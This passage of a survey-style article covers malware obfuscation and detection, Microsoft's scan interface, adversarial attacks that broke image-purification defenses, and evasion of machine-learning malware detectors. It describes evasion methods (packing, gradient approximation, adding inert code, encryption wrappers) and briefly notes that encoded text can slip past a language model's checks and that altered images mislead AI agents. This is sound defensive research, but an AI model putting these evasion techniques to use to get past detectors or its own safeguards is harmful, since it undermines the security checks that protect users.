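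This proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, and if a program returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever. With s bits of memory and an input of size n, Bueno and colleagues calculate that there are at most

b(n) = 2^(s+1) · 2^s · 2^((s+1)·2^s) · (n + 1)

states. The factors count the possible contents of the processor's working register, its position in the program, the contents of memory and the amount of input still unread. A detector can run the program for b(n) steps, and if it hasn't unpacked by then, it never will on that input. Detection is therefore decidable, but the method is useless in practice. With s = 3, the bound is already about 550 billion times n + 1, and for a real computer the calculation would far outlast the universe.

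Bueno and colleagues also considered a more realistic version with a time limit, which asks whether any input makes a given program unpack within t steps. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof again uses 3SAT, with a program that unpacks only if its input satisfies a formula.

*Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) showed that identifying a virus can be hard even when the defender already knows it. Spinellis designed a virus that carries a logical formula, a counter and a flag. Each new copy tries the next combination of true and false values, raises the counter by one and sets the flag to true if any combination so far has satisfied the formula. With the formula "x₀ or x₁, and not x₀", the first two combinations fail and the third succeeds,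 so after four generations the virus has a counter of 4 and a true flag. To decide whether a file with that counter and flag descends from the original virus, a detector has to determine whether the formula has a solution.

Spinellis then pointed out an easy way around his own theorem, which rules out a detector that is both fast and always correct. A scanner can look for the part of the virus that makes the copies and ignore the counter and the flag. This scan takes time proportional to the file's length. It will sometimes report a file that could never have descended from the virus, but few users would object.

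Hard problems can also become manageable in the cases that arise in practice. Bueno and colleagues cite computer chip verification, where exact methods could handle about 16 one-bit memory elements in the early 1980s and about 5,000 three decades later, even though the problem remained NP-complete. Malware is less favorable because its authors can deliberately choose hard instances, as Moser and colleagues did.

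### The cost of blocking packed software

A scanner that can't undo a disguise could treat the disguise as evidence of malware. Moser and colleagues considered flagging programs with obvious signs of obfuscation, but warned that companies also use obfuscation to protect their intellectual property. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) measured how common this is in files that a security company had collected from its customers over three years. At least 75% of the malicious programs were packed, but so were up to half of the harmless ones, which a scanner that blocked every packed program would also block.

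Many scanners were already close to doing this. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with Themida, a commercial protector, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus engines on each file. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them as malicious.

Machine-learning classifiers are especially prone to this error, because recognizing a packer is much easier than recognizing malicious code. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on harmless programs packed with one group of packers and malicious programs packed with another. It learned to label everything from the first group harmless and everything from the second malicious, whatever the program did. When both kinds of program used the same packers in equal proportions, the classifier did fairly well, because most packers leave traces of the original file. Those traces may have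 nothing to do with what the program does.

The classifier also failed on packers it had not seen. When the researchers left one packer out of the training data and tested on it, the false positive rate was 43.65% for tElock, 47.49% for PECompact and 83.06% for kkrunchy. They also wrote their own packer, which encrypted the whole program, and even a classifier trained on its output couldn't tell harmless files from malicious ones. Many researchers take their training labels from VirusTotal, so a packed harmless program that VirusTotal's engines wrongly flag can become an example of malware for the next classifier.

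### Scanning and observing programs as they run

Most malware has to remove its disguise before it can do its work, so a defender can let it do so and scan the result without knowing how the disguise works. OmniUnpack, a 2007 system that Christodorescu helped to design, tracks which parts of memory a program writes to and calls a virus scanner whenever the program is about to run newly written code. Unlike the 2005 normalizer, it doesn't have to detect when unpacking ends. A Type VI packer can still defeat a signature that spans several pieces of the program, since those pieces are never in memory together.

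Other systems ignore the code and record what the program does. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) lists the usual observations, including calls to the operating system, files created or deleted, changes to the Windows registry and network connections. Reordered code and junk instructions have little effect on this record.

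Observing a program as it runs also has drawbacks. The analyst usually runs it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, which takes far more computing resources than reading the file. Malware often checks for signs of a virtual machine and behaves harmlessly if it finds them. A single run also shows only one path through the program, so the analyst can miss code that runs only when triggered. Researchers had built tools to explore the other paths, and Sharif and colleagues designed their obfuscation to defeat those tools.

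### Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface

Scripts are a particular problem for file scanners. A script can store its real content as encoded text and decode it in memory, without writing the decoded text to disk. But the interpreter, the program that runs the script, can run only ordinary code, so the script has to decode its content first.

The Antimalware Scan Interface, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 10 in 2015, takes advantage of this. PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, is the standard example. Just before PowerShell runs a piece of code, it passes the text through the interface to the installed antivirus product, and it refuses to run code that the product identifies as malicious. If the code decodes a further layer and tries to run it, PowerShell submits that layer too. The antivirus product doesn't need a decoder for each encoding, because the attacker's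 script has already done the decoding.

The antivirus product inspects an exact copy of what the interpreter is about to run, which removes the main risk of inspecting a copy. Microsoft later extended the interface to macros in Office documents. Office records a macro's calls to sensitive system functions and submits the record when the macro makes a risky call.

The interface doesn't make the decoded code canonical, so an attacker can still rename variables or rearrange commands, and the antivirus product has to recognize the result. Only programs that call the interface benefit, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to disable it from inside the process running their script. The interface also depends on a step at which decoded text exists separately from the action it causes. A script interpreter always has such a step, but a language model that can read a cipher may not.

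### Normalization inside current scanners

By 2015 normalization was still in use, but it had become one step among several. Nearly all antivirus products by then included some form of general unpacking before they applied their signatures, according to Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues. Products differed in how much they normalized.

Obfuscation can have uneven effects on the detection of Android malware. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on the Effects of Code Obfuscations* (2018) found that it reduced the average detection rate of the top products from 87% to 67%. One kind of change that the study classed as trivial lowered a product's detection rate by 28% on average. Products that thoroughly normalized trivial changes should not have lost so many detections to them. Combining several changes generally had no more effect than making a single one. Making a program call its functions indirectly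 increased the chance that a product would label an app malicious.

*Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) examined more closely how the engines responded to transformed apps. The researchers started with 23,184 apps, some malicious, some harmless and some in between, and applied six kinds of transformation to produce about 179,000 apps. Over a month they collected 971,000 reports from more than 70 engines on VirusTotal. They knew exactly what each transformation had changed, so if an engine's verdict changed when only one feature of an app had changed, they could infer that the engine was probably relying on that feature.

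The study cautions that a missed detection doesn't always prove that a disguise is strong. An engine may have relied on a detail that has little to do with what the app does, so that almost any change to that detail would have worked. The study also criticizes researchers who use online scanning results carelessly. Raff and Nicholas report that engines' verdicts on new files can take several months to settle, and that some engines appear to change their verdicts in response to others. Some of the differences seen within a single month may therefore be unrelated to the transformations.

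## Image transformations that failed against informed attackers, from 2016

Malware authors disguise a program by changing much of its file. Attackers can fool an image classifier with a much smaller change, one that people don't notice but that makes the classifier mislabel the picture. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Because the change is so small, mild processing seemed likely to remove it. By 2016 some researchers had tried JPEG compression, and more elaborate transformations soon followed.

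### Why small changes looked removable

Let x be an image with the correct label y, and x′ the attacker's version, which has to stay within a set distance of x. To find a suitable x′, most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss, a measure of its error. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change increases the error. The simplest attack takes one step of size ε in that direction:

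x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)).

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

An adversarial image x′ contains a faint pattern fitted to one classifier and one exact arrangement of pixels. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, reasoned that altering the pattern's structure might undo its effect while leaving the picture recognizable to a classifier. Their defense applies a transformation g to the input, so the classifier labels g(x′) instead of x′.

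They tried five transformations:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops, enlarges each to the original size and averages the classifier's predictions. This moves the pattern out of position.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each color value to one of eight levels.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail. Guo and colleagues used a quality setting of 75 out of 100.
- Total variance minimization drops about half the pixels at random and reconstructs the simplest image that fits the rest.
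- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a database of a million patches of clean images.

For total variance minimization, let M be 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for each pixel dropped. The defense looks for the image z that minimizes

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z),

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. The first term keeps z close to the input, and the second favors smooth images, in which a faint pattern should not survive.

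Quilting leaves none of the attacker's pixels in the finished image, but those pixels still determine which patches the program picks, because it searches the database for patches similar to the ones it received.

### The 60% and 90% claims

Guo and colleagues tested the defenses on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, with a classifier that labeled 76% of unaltered images correctly. In their gray-box tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the defense. Against four attack methods, the classifier labeled 40–60% of images correctly with cropping and 30–40% with total variance minimization or quilting. Retraining the classifier on transformed images improved the results. The researchers reported that their best defense stopped 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks.

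The transformations reduced accuracy on ordinary images. With no attack, the retrained classifiers were right 65.4% of the time with cropping, 66.3% with total variance minimization and 69.7% with quilting.

Guo and colleagues thought their two best defenses worked well because they were hard to differentiate, so an attacker could not easily calculate a gradient through them, and random, so the attacker could not know which version of the image the classifier would receive. They expected the defenses to protect the classifier even from an attacker who knew the transformation, but none of their reported experiments included one, and they left attacks designed against the defenses to future work.

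### Masked gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, did that work. A defense masks gradients if it leaves an attacker without useful gradients for finding adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual search for them stalls. Athalye and colleagues called the effect "obfuscated gradients" when it follows from the defense's design, and they found three forms of it:

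- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step can't be differentiated.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, typically because the defense repeats a calculation many times.

Bit-depth reduction shatters gradients by rounding pixel values. With eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, pixel values of 0.45 and 0.46 both round to 0.43, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it. But changing a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 moves its rounded value from 0.43 to 0.57. A small change can therefore get through the transformation and even grow, which the attacker can't tell from the gradient.

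Athalye and colleagues' answer was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Calculating a gradient takes two passes, one forward through the system to get the output and one backward to trace how each pixel affected it. BPDA uses the real transformation on the forward pass and substitutes something smoother on the backward pass. If f is the classifier and g leaves images roughly unchanged, so that g(x) ≈ x, the substitute can simply be a function that does nothing:

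∇ₓ f(g(x)) |ₓ₌ₓ̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) |ₓ₌g(x̂).

The attacker transforms the current image x̂, calculates the classifier's gradient there, and uses that gradient to update x̂ as if there had been no transformation. Each step is slightly wrong, so the search usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. A defender can't easily prevent this, because a transformation that changed images enough to spoil the approximation would often spoil the classifier's accuracy too.

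For randomness they used Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, which Athalye had developed with others in 2017. If t is a transformation drawn at random from a set T, the attacker tries to fool the classifier on average over all the draws, using the identity

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))], with t drawn from T.

In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker samples several transformations at each step, calculates a gradient for each and follows the average. One defense presented in 2018 randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". EOT reduced that classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack counted only if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten.

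Athalye and colleagues then attacked all five of Guo and colleagues' transformations. They needed only EOT against cropping and only BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, but both against total variance minimization and quilting. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defense with a change about 1% of the size of the image, the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The attack also made the classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder than just causing a mistake. Guo and colleagues had compared their defenses with earlier work at about 6%, so knowing the defense let an attacker do far more damage with a much smaller change.

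Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. One defense that held up was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples instead of cleaning the input. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories.

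They also listed signs that a defense is masking gradients. One is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image, which means its search is failing. Another is that an attacker who can use gradients does worse than one who can't.

Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, acknowledged a consensus that input transformations remained vulnerable, but proposed one that they thought would resist the new techniques. Before classifying an image, their defense runs an attack on it against a separate, simpler model. The attack adds strong noise through a series of random and non-differentiable steps. BPDA worked against one or two steps but rarely against more than four, because the approximation errors accumulated. The researchers tested many attacks, but their argument still relied on the gradient being hard to estimate, an assumption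 that had failed before.

### Purification with diffusion models

Other defenders replaced hand-designed transformations with generative models, which learn from clean images what a normal image looks like, hoping they could move an attacked image back among the normal ones. Athalye and colleagues attacked two such defenses, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. They reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%. Against Defense-GAN, they found adversarial examples among the images that its generative model could produce, which the defense would have left unchanged if it had worked perfectly. Their practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time because the real defense was imperfect and sometimes altered these images.

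Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a stronger version called DiffPure. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked image xₐ:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε.

Here ε is random noise, t\* sets how much of it to add, and α(t\*) shrinks as t\* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. t\* has to be large enough to obscure the attacker's pattern but small enough to leave the picture recognizable.

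DiffPure kept 70.64% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly labeled when attacks could change each color value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, reached 65.24%. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that used gradients of the whole defense. Computing these gradients normally takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which solves another equation instead of storing every step. They acknowledged that purification was too slow for real-time use and that the method could not handle changes to an image's colors.

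In September 2023 Jain and colleagues still described diffusion purification as unbroken, though they cited analyses suggesting that it was insecure and that attacking it just took too much computation. Its measured strength had already dropped that March, when Lee and Kim (2023) showed in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the adjoint method gave attackers poor gradients. They instead ran the purification with fewer denoising steps and calculated gradients through it directly. Under otherwise comparable attacks, accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with theirs. Later that year *DiffAttack* (2023) listed vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness as the obstacles that had protected diffusion purifiers from earlier attacks. Two of these were on Athalye and colleagues' list from 2018.

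*ADBM* (2024) calculated the full gradients, took 200 attack steps and got a figure for DiffPure close to Lee and Kim's. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then corrected errors in how earlier software calculated these gradients. DiffPure is random, so an image that fails to fool the classifier once may succeed on the next try. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already pointed out that tests with a single purification understate the risk from an attacker who can resubmit an image. Kassis and colleagues therefore purified each image ten times and changed the criteria for a successful attack, using any mistake as one criterion and a wrong majority verdict as another.

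| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Attacked images labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, direct gradients through a shortened purification | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, full gradients | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten purifications correct | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, smooth changes, majority verdict | 3.13% |

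The tests did not all use the same classifier, so small differences mean little. The attack in the bottom row also limits changes by a measure of visible similarity instead of a maximum per pixel, and it spreads them smoothly over neighboring pixels, so the added noise masks them less easily. Its result does not directly refute the 70.64%, but a defense against changes that people don't notice should withstand these as well.

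Much of DiffPure's apparent strength came from randomness. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the random values that the purifier would use, and the defense lost most of its effect. They concluded that DiffPure mainly steered attackers away from the best direction for an attack and could be weak at removing their changes to the image. Nie and colleagues' own results provided some evidence of this, since accuracy under attack dropped from 70.64% to 39.86% when they replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one.

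MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%, but a masked gradient made that figure misleading. According to Kassis and colleagues, an attacker needs second derivatives to trace the effect of the guidance, and standard software does not calculate them by default. With the right derivatives, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote, and only 2.73% of images survived all 128 purifications.

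This pattern has continued. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends a blurring step programmed to stop gradients from reaching the attacker, and counts the resulting gain as robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes researchers testing an improved defense only against the attack that had broken an earlier one. *TARO* (2026) found that two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% against Kassis and colleagues' attack, which uses smooth changes, while its own purifier did substantially better. But that attack predates the new purifier, and earlier designs also looked strong until someone built an attack specifically for them.

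### No original to restore

A malware normalizer can aim for a canonical form because some programs are equivalent. Images are only similar, and similarity isn't transitive. If x is close enough to x′, and x′ to x″, x and x″ may still be too far apart. Enough small steps lead from a photo of a cat to a photo of a dog, so a graph of permitted changes, like the one researchers drew for source code, would put all images in a single component. A normalizer that always gave similar images the same output would therefore have to give every image the same output.

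Image defenses therefore aim for something looser, a cleaned image that is probably near the original. Nie and colleagues' mathematics shows how loose this is. With high probability, they proved, the distance between the clean image x and the purified image x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖εₐ‖ + √(e^(2γ(t\*)) − 1) · C₁ + γ(t\*) · C₂,

where εₐ is the attacker's change, γ(t\*) grows with the added noise, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on the noise level. The right-hand side is never smaller than the attacker's change. The bound limits the damage from purification but does not guarantee that the purified image is any closer to the original than the attacked one was. In experiments on several purifiers, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that they rarely reversed an attacker's changes and mostly smoothed them in a consistent direction.

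An attacker who knows the defense can treat the transformation and the classifier as one larger classifier, and search for a harmful change to the image using all of its layers. Kassis and colleagues argue that the purifier even becomes the main target. It is itself a neural network, and an attacker can exploit its weaknesses to make it produce images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Cost and secrecy

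Defenders can reply that few real attackers have complete knowledge and unlimited computing power. Athalye and colleagues accepted that quilting might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it worked, but they rejected artificial limits on computation. They argued that a defense that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. Jain and colleagues do count added computation as protection, and they consider defending against an attacker with complete knowledge too strict a standard for many systems.

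Keeping a defense secret helps until attackers learn what it is. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents on web pages whose images an attacker had altered. With JPEG compression, the agents' accuracy fell from 40.0% when the attacker didn't know the defense to 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drops are large enough to be convincing.

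How much a defender has to keep secret is less clear. Wang, Zheng and colleagues built their attack on one publicly available purifier, simplified to three denoising steps, and then tried the altered images on eight purifiers that the attack had never used. All the systems shared a classifier that the attacker knew. An ordinary attack that ignored purification fooled the classifier 6.0% of the time behind DiffPure and 19.4% of the time behind JPEG compression. The new attack raised these rates to 63.6% and 82.2%, changing no color value by more than 4 levels out of 255. It took about 2.3 minutes per image. The result shows that hiding the purifier alone is not enough, but leaves open how well hiding the classifier too would work.

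Attacking an image classifier takes a few minutes per image, so the computing time required is a weak defense, though Jain and colleagues thought it might protect text models better.

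## Normalization for machine-learning malware detectors, from 2019

Once antivirus products began to use classifiers that learn from examples, malware authors had to fool a model, as attackers on image classifiers do. They also had to keep the program working, and changing arbitrary bytes usually breaks a program, whereas any pixel of a photo can be changed without making the image invalid. Unlike an altered image, a program changed under this constraint has an equivalent original for a normalizer to restore.

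### What learned detectors read

Signature scanners recognize only malware that someone has already collected. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the antivirus company Kaspersky was detecting an average of 360,000 malicious files a day at the end of 2020, over 90% of them Windows programs. A machine-learning detector uses patterns from a large set of labeled examples to estimate how likely a file is to be malicious, so it can flag a program that nobody has analyzed.

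*Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes two main designs for malware detectors. In one, a neural network such as MalConv reads a file's raw bytes. MalConv converts each byte into eight numbers, which it learns in training so that bytes with similar roles get similar numbers. It applies 128 learned filters to successive blocks of 500 bytes and keeps only each filter's strongest response in the file. A final layer turns those 128 values into a probability that the file is malware. The other design uses features experts chose. One such classifier applies decision trees to 2,381 features, including the system functions a program imports, properties of its header and how random its bytes look.

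Neither design runs the program, so content with no effect on the program's behavior can still affect the score. Windows program files have plenty of room for such content. They begin with a header for the old MS-DOS system, of which current versions of Windows use only two values. The code and data follow in sections, often with padding between them because each section must start at a multiple of a fixed number. Bytes after the last section may never be loaded into memory. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "semantic gap" for this difference between what a detector reads and what the computer uses.

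Demetrio and colleagues evaded most of the classifiers they tested by changing about 2% of a file's bytes. MalConv was especially vulnerable because it doesn't use the position of a pattern, so strong responses to added bytes can displace responses to the program. A network that tracked position resisted most of the attacks, but not those that shifted the file's original content.

### One addition for many programs

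A learned detector weighs evidence from the whole file, so the same addition can sometimes disguise many programs. The arithmetic is simplest for DREBIN, an Android malware classifier that checks an app for thousands of features, such as permissions and web addresses. Its score is

h(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the app has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the weight of that feature and b is a constant. A positive score means malware.

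Suppose three features that are common in harmless apps have weights of −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6. Adding all three to any app that lacks them lowers its score by 1.5, whatever the app does, so the same addition disguises every such app that scored below 1.5. It would not evade a signature scanner, because the bytes that match the signature would still be in the file.

Researchers call a reusable change of this kind a universal adversarial perturbation. The attacker searches for it once and can then apply it to new malware with little effort. Researchers have found such perturbations for real programs as well as for lists of features. They have also retrained classifiers on these perturbations, which forces attackers to search for new ones.

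Reused changes were less effective against defended classifiers in two studies. *StratDef* (2022) tested 1,541 disguised samples from one malware collection and 2,217 from another, made with changes that had worked on more than one program. Most defended models kept their accuracy above 90%. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) also found that most defenses withstood reused changes, though attackers got past DeepMTD and MTDeep more often.

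In both studies, the reused changes were ones that recurred across attacks on individual programs. An attacker who searched from the start for a change that works on many programs might do better, so these results probably understate the risk.

### Four conditions for a working attack

An attacker who knows which features to change still has to produce a program with those features. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish an attack on the list of features from a problem-space attack, which changes the real object. The two can produce different features. Adding a call to a system function, for example, also requires code to prepare its inputs, and that code adds features of its own. The paper calls these side-effect features, and they can raise or lower the detector's score.

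They set four conditions for a problem-space attack:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker is able to make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the changed object still does what the original did. In practice, the attacker checks this with a set of tests.
- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives any cleaning the attacker expects, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

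Let z be the original program, T the attacker's changes, φ the step that extracts features, and f the classifier's preference for "malicious" over "harmless". The attacker looks for an available T that minimizes

f(φ(T(z))),

subject to

- T(z) and z giving the same result on every test of behavior,
- π(T(z)) = 1 for every plausibility check π, and
- A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected preprocessing step A.

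The attack succeeds if f falls below zero.

The condition A(T(z)) = T(z) requires that preprocessing leave the disguised program T(z) unchanged. Suppose the defender had a perfect normalizer N, which gives equivalent programs the same output. Since T(z) and z are equivalent, N(T(z)) = N(z). The condition also requires N(T(z)) = T(z), so T(z) = N(z). The attacker could then submit only the canonical form N(z), and a detector that recognized it would stop every attack that meets the condition and uses a program equivalent to z.

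Real preprocessing removes only some disguises, so in practice an attacker can use the condition to work out which changes to avoid. The condition is also stricter than an attack requires, because a disguise that preprocessing partly removes may still fool the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues add that preprocessing can itself create an opening for attackers, as in attacks on image classifiers that exploit the resizing step.

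They used these conditions to compare earlier attacks. One attack on Windows malware detectors appended bytes to the end of the file, so it fails if the defender removes unneeded bytes. An attack on detectors of malicious PDFs depended on whether the file contained font objects, a feature that a defender could easily discard.

They designed their own attack on Android detectors with preprocessing in mind. It copies code from harmless apps into the malicious app, where that code never runs. A tool that removes unreachable code would normally delete it, so the researchers put it behind opaque predicates, hard-to-analyze conditions that had already caused problems for the normalizers of 2005 and 2007. Using a collection of about 170,000 apps, they attacked both DREBIN and a version of it hardened against evasion. Excluding apps on which their software failed, they disguised every malicious app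 that the classifiers had detected, typically in a few minutes each.

### Changes with a clear inverse

File changes differ in how much a defender has to work out before undoing them.

| Change to the file | Does it affect code that runs? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes added after the last section | No | Remove them or overwrite them with zeros |
| Content placed in the padding between sections | No | Reset the padding to zeros |
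| Extra section of data that the program never uses | No | Overwrite sections that contain no instructions |
| Added code that never runs | No | Prove that it can't run, then delete it |
| Instructions replaced or reordered | Yes | Choose one standard version |
| Code moved elsewhere, with junk added | Yes | Prove that the junk does nothing, then move the code back |

The top three rows require little more than reading the file's layout correctly. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2019) describes a simple defense of this kind. It uses a disassembler to find every section without instructions and fills those sections with zeros before the detector reads the file. An earlier attack, which appended specially chosen bytes, almost always fooled undefended detectors. With the defense in place, the attack's success rate fell below 15% in most cases.

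The defense also erases a program's real data, which the detector could have used. After erasure, the detector's accuracy was 99% on malicious programs and 93% on harmless ones. Lucas and colleagues describe this accuracy as high, but it means the detector flags about 7% of harmless programs as malicious, which is too many false alarms for use on most computers.

Erasing data had almost no effect on Lucas and colleagues' own attack, which rewrites the program's instructions. One version of the attack still made MalConv misclassify 92% of malicious programs and all the harmless ones.

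### PEberus and the 2020 competition

Microsoft held a competition in 2020 that tested defenses against independent attackers. Each defense had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag at most 1% of harmless programs and reach each decision within five seconds. Attackers then tried to disguise 50 malicious programs. They could submit files to a defense, but learned only whether it flagged each one. The organizers ran the files that got through to check that they behaved like the originals.

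Quiring and colleagues won with PEberus, which applies three checks before its classifiers:

- The slack-space check flags a file if the padding between its sections contains anything other than zeros.
- The appended-data check compares the data after the last section with the size of the whole file, and flags a high ratio.
- The duplicate check flags a file with two identical sections, unless they are empty. It stops an attacker from adding the same harmless content repeatedly.

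These checks reject a file instead of cleaning it, on the assumption that ordinary programs rarely have such features. PEberus also does some normalization. Three of its classifiers read a file only up to the size it occupies in memory, which cuts off much of what an attacker might append. One of the three also leaves out text strings when it calculates byte statistics.

Another classifier in PEberus is monotonic, meaning that extra content can raise a file's malware score but never lower it. Attackers therefore can't disguise malware from it by adding content, so no normalizer has to find and remove the additions. However, monotonic classifiers generally detect less malware, and monotonicity is hard to get in a neural network. Lucas and colleagues found that a network with a similar restriction on only its last layer was as vulnerable as an undefended one.

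PEberus flags a file if any of PEberus's components flags it, or if it closely resembles a file PEberus has already caught. Of the working disguised files that got past at least one of the three defenses in the competition, 23% got past PEberus, while 58% and 94% got past the other two.

Five attackers took part. One added content from harmless programs, either after the last section or in a new one, and got nothing past PEberus. Another used self-signed certificates and got 18% of the files past it. The most successful team encrypted and encoded each malicious program and put it inside another program that would restore it. The team got all 50 files past PEberus with only 741 queries.

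PEberus made additions to unused space ineffective, at least for these attackers, who switched to the older method of packing. Like the scanners that packing had defeated years earlier, PEberus couldn't read a program that was still encrypted. Quiring and colleagues suggested also analyzing the program as it runs. The competition doesn't show how much the three checks contributed, because the classifiers and the memory of earlier files were also running.

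### A canonical form for machine code

Lucas and colleagues' attack changes instructions that the program runs. One kind of change replaces instructions with equivalents, uses different registers or reorders steps that don't depend on each other. The other moves code to a new place in the file and inserts semantic nops, the junk code that earlier normalizers tried to remove. The attack keeps the changes that bring the detector closer to a mistake.

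Random changes of the same kinds almost never fooled the detectors, but the guided attack succeeded nearly every time in many tests. It also worked on commercial products. The researchers submitted 95 malicious programs to 68 antivirus engines. A median of 55 engines detected the original programs, compared with about 43 after random changes and 33 to 36 after the attack. Packing the programs with a popular tool raised the median to 59, so packing alone no longer hid malware well from many products.

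Adversarial training had protected image classifiers better than preprocessing had, but it was too slow for malware detectors. Attacking a single program took between 283 and 4,424 seconds on average, depending on the version of the attack. The researchers estimated that one pass through the training data, with a new attack on every program, would take several weeks.

They turned to normalization for the equivalent replacements. Let [x] be the set of programs that these replacements can produce from x. The normalizer looks for norm(x), the member of [x] that comes first when all the members are sorted by their bytes:

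norm(x) ∈ [x], and norm(x) ≤ x′ for every x′ in [x].

For example, subtracting −32 from a register gives the same result as adding 32 to it. In hexadecimal, the subtraction is 83 E8 E0 and the addition is 83 C0 20. Their first bytes match, and C0 comes before E8, so the normalizer chooses the addition. It applies the same rule when choosing registers and ordering instructions.

The normalizer can get stuck if it accepts only changes that move the program earlier in the order. In one of Lucas and colleagues' examples, swapping two registers or two instructions alone moves the program later, but making both swaps moves it earlier. Walenstein and colleagues had solved a similar problem by adding rules until every sequence of changes led to the same form. When Lucas and colleagues' algorithm gets stuck, it instead restarts from a random equivalent program.

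With enough rounds, it is certain to find the canonical form. Two programs of moderate size took about 2,000 rounds to reach the same result every time. That is too slow for everyday scanning, so the experiments used ten rounds, which was enough against attacks that used only equivalent replacements. The success rate of these attacks against the Endgame detector fell from 62% to 3% for malicious programs made to look harmless, and from 74% to 0% for harmless programs made to look malicious. Accuracy on unaltered programs didn't change.

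Ten rounds only approximate the canonical form, so two versions of the same program can still come out different. The defense probably worked partly because normalization replaced the attacker's carefully chosen version with an untuned one, and random versions rarely fool the detector. An attacker who knew the algorithm could search for a program that still fooled the detector after ten rounds, but the researchers didn't test this.

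They also noted that an attacker can get around normalization in general by using a kind of replacement the normalizer doesn't cover or by making the code too hard to analyze. Difficulty of analysis is a worse problem for moved code. Lucas and colleagues considered a normalizer that would delete the junk and put the displaced instructions back, but concluded that attackers could defeat it with opaque predicates, which could also defeat earlier normalizers. An attacker who accepts that the program may very occasionally malfunction could instead use a condition that almost always has the same outcome.

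### Masking instructions at random

The alternative defense hides part of the program from the detector by setting a random subset of the instruction bytes to zero. The altered program would probably crash, but this doesn't matter because the detector only inspects a copy.

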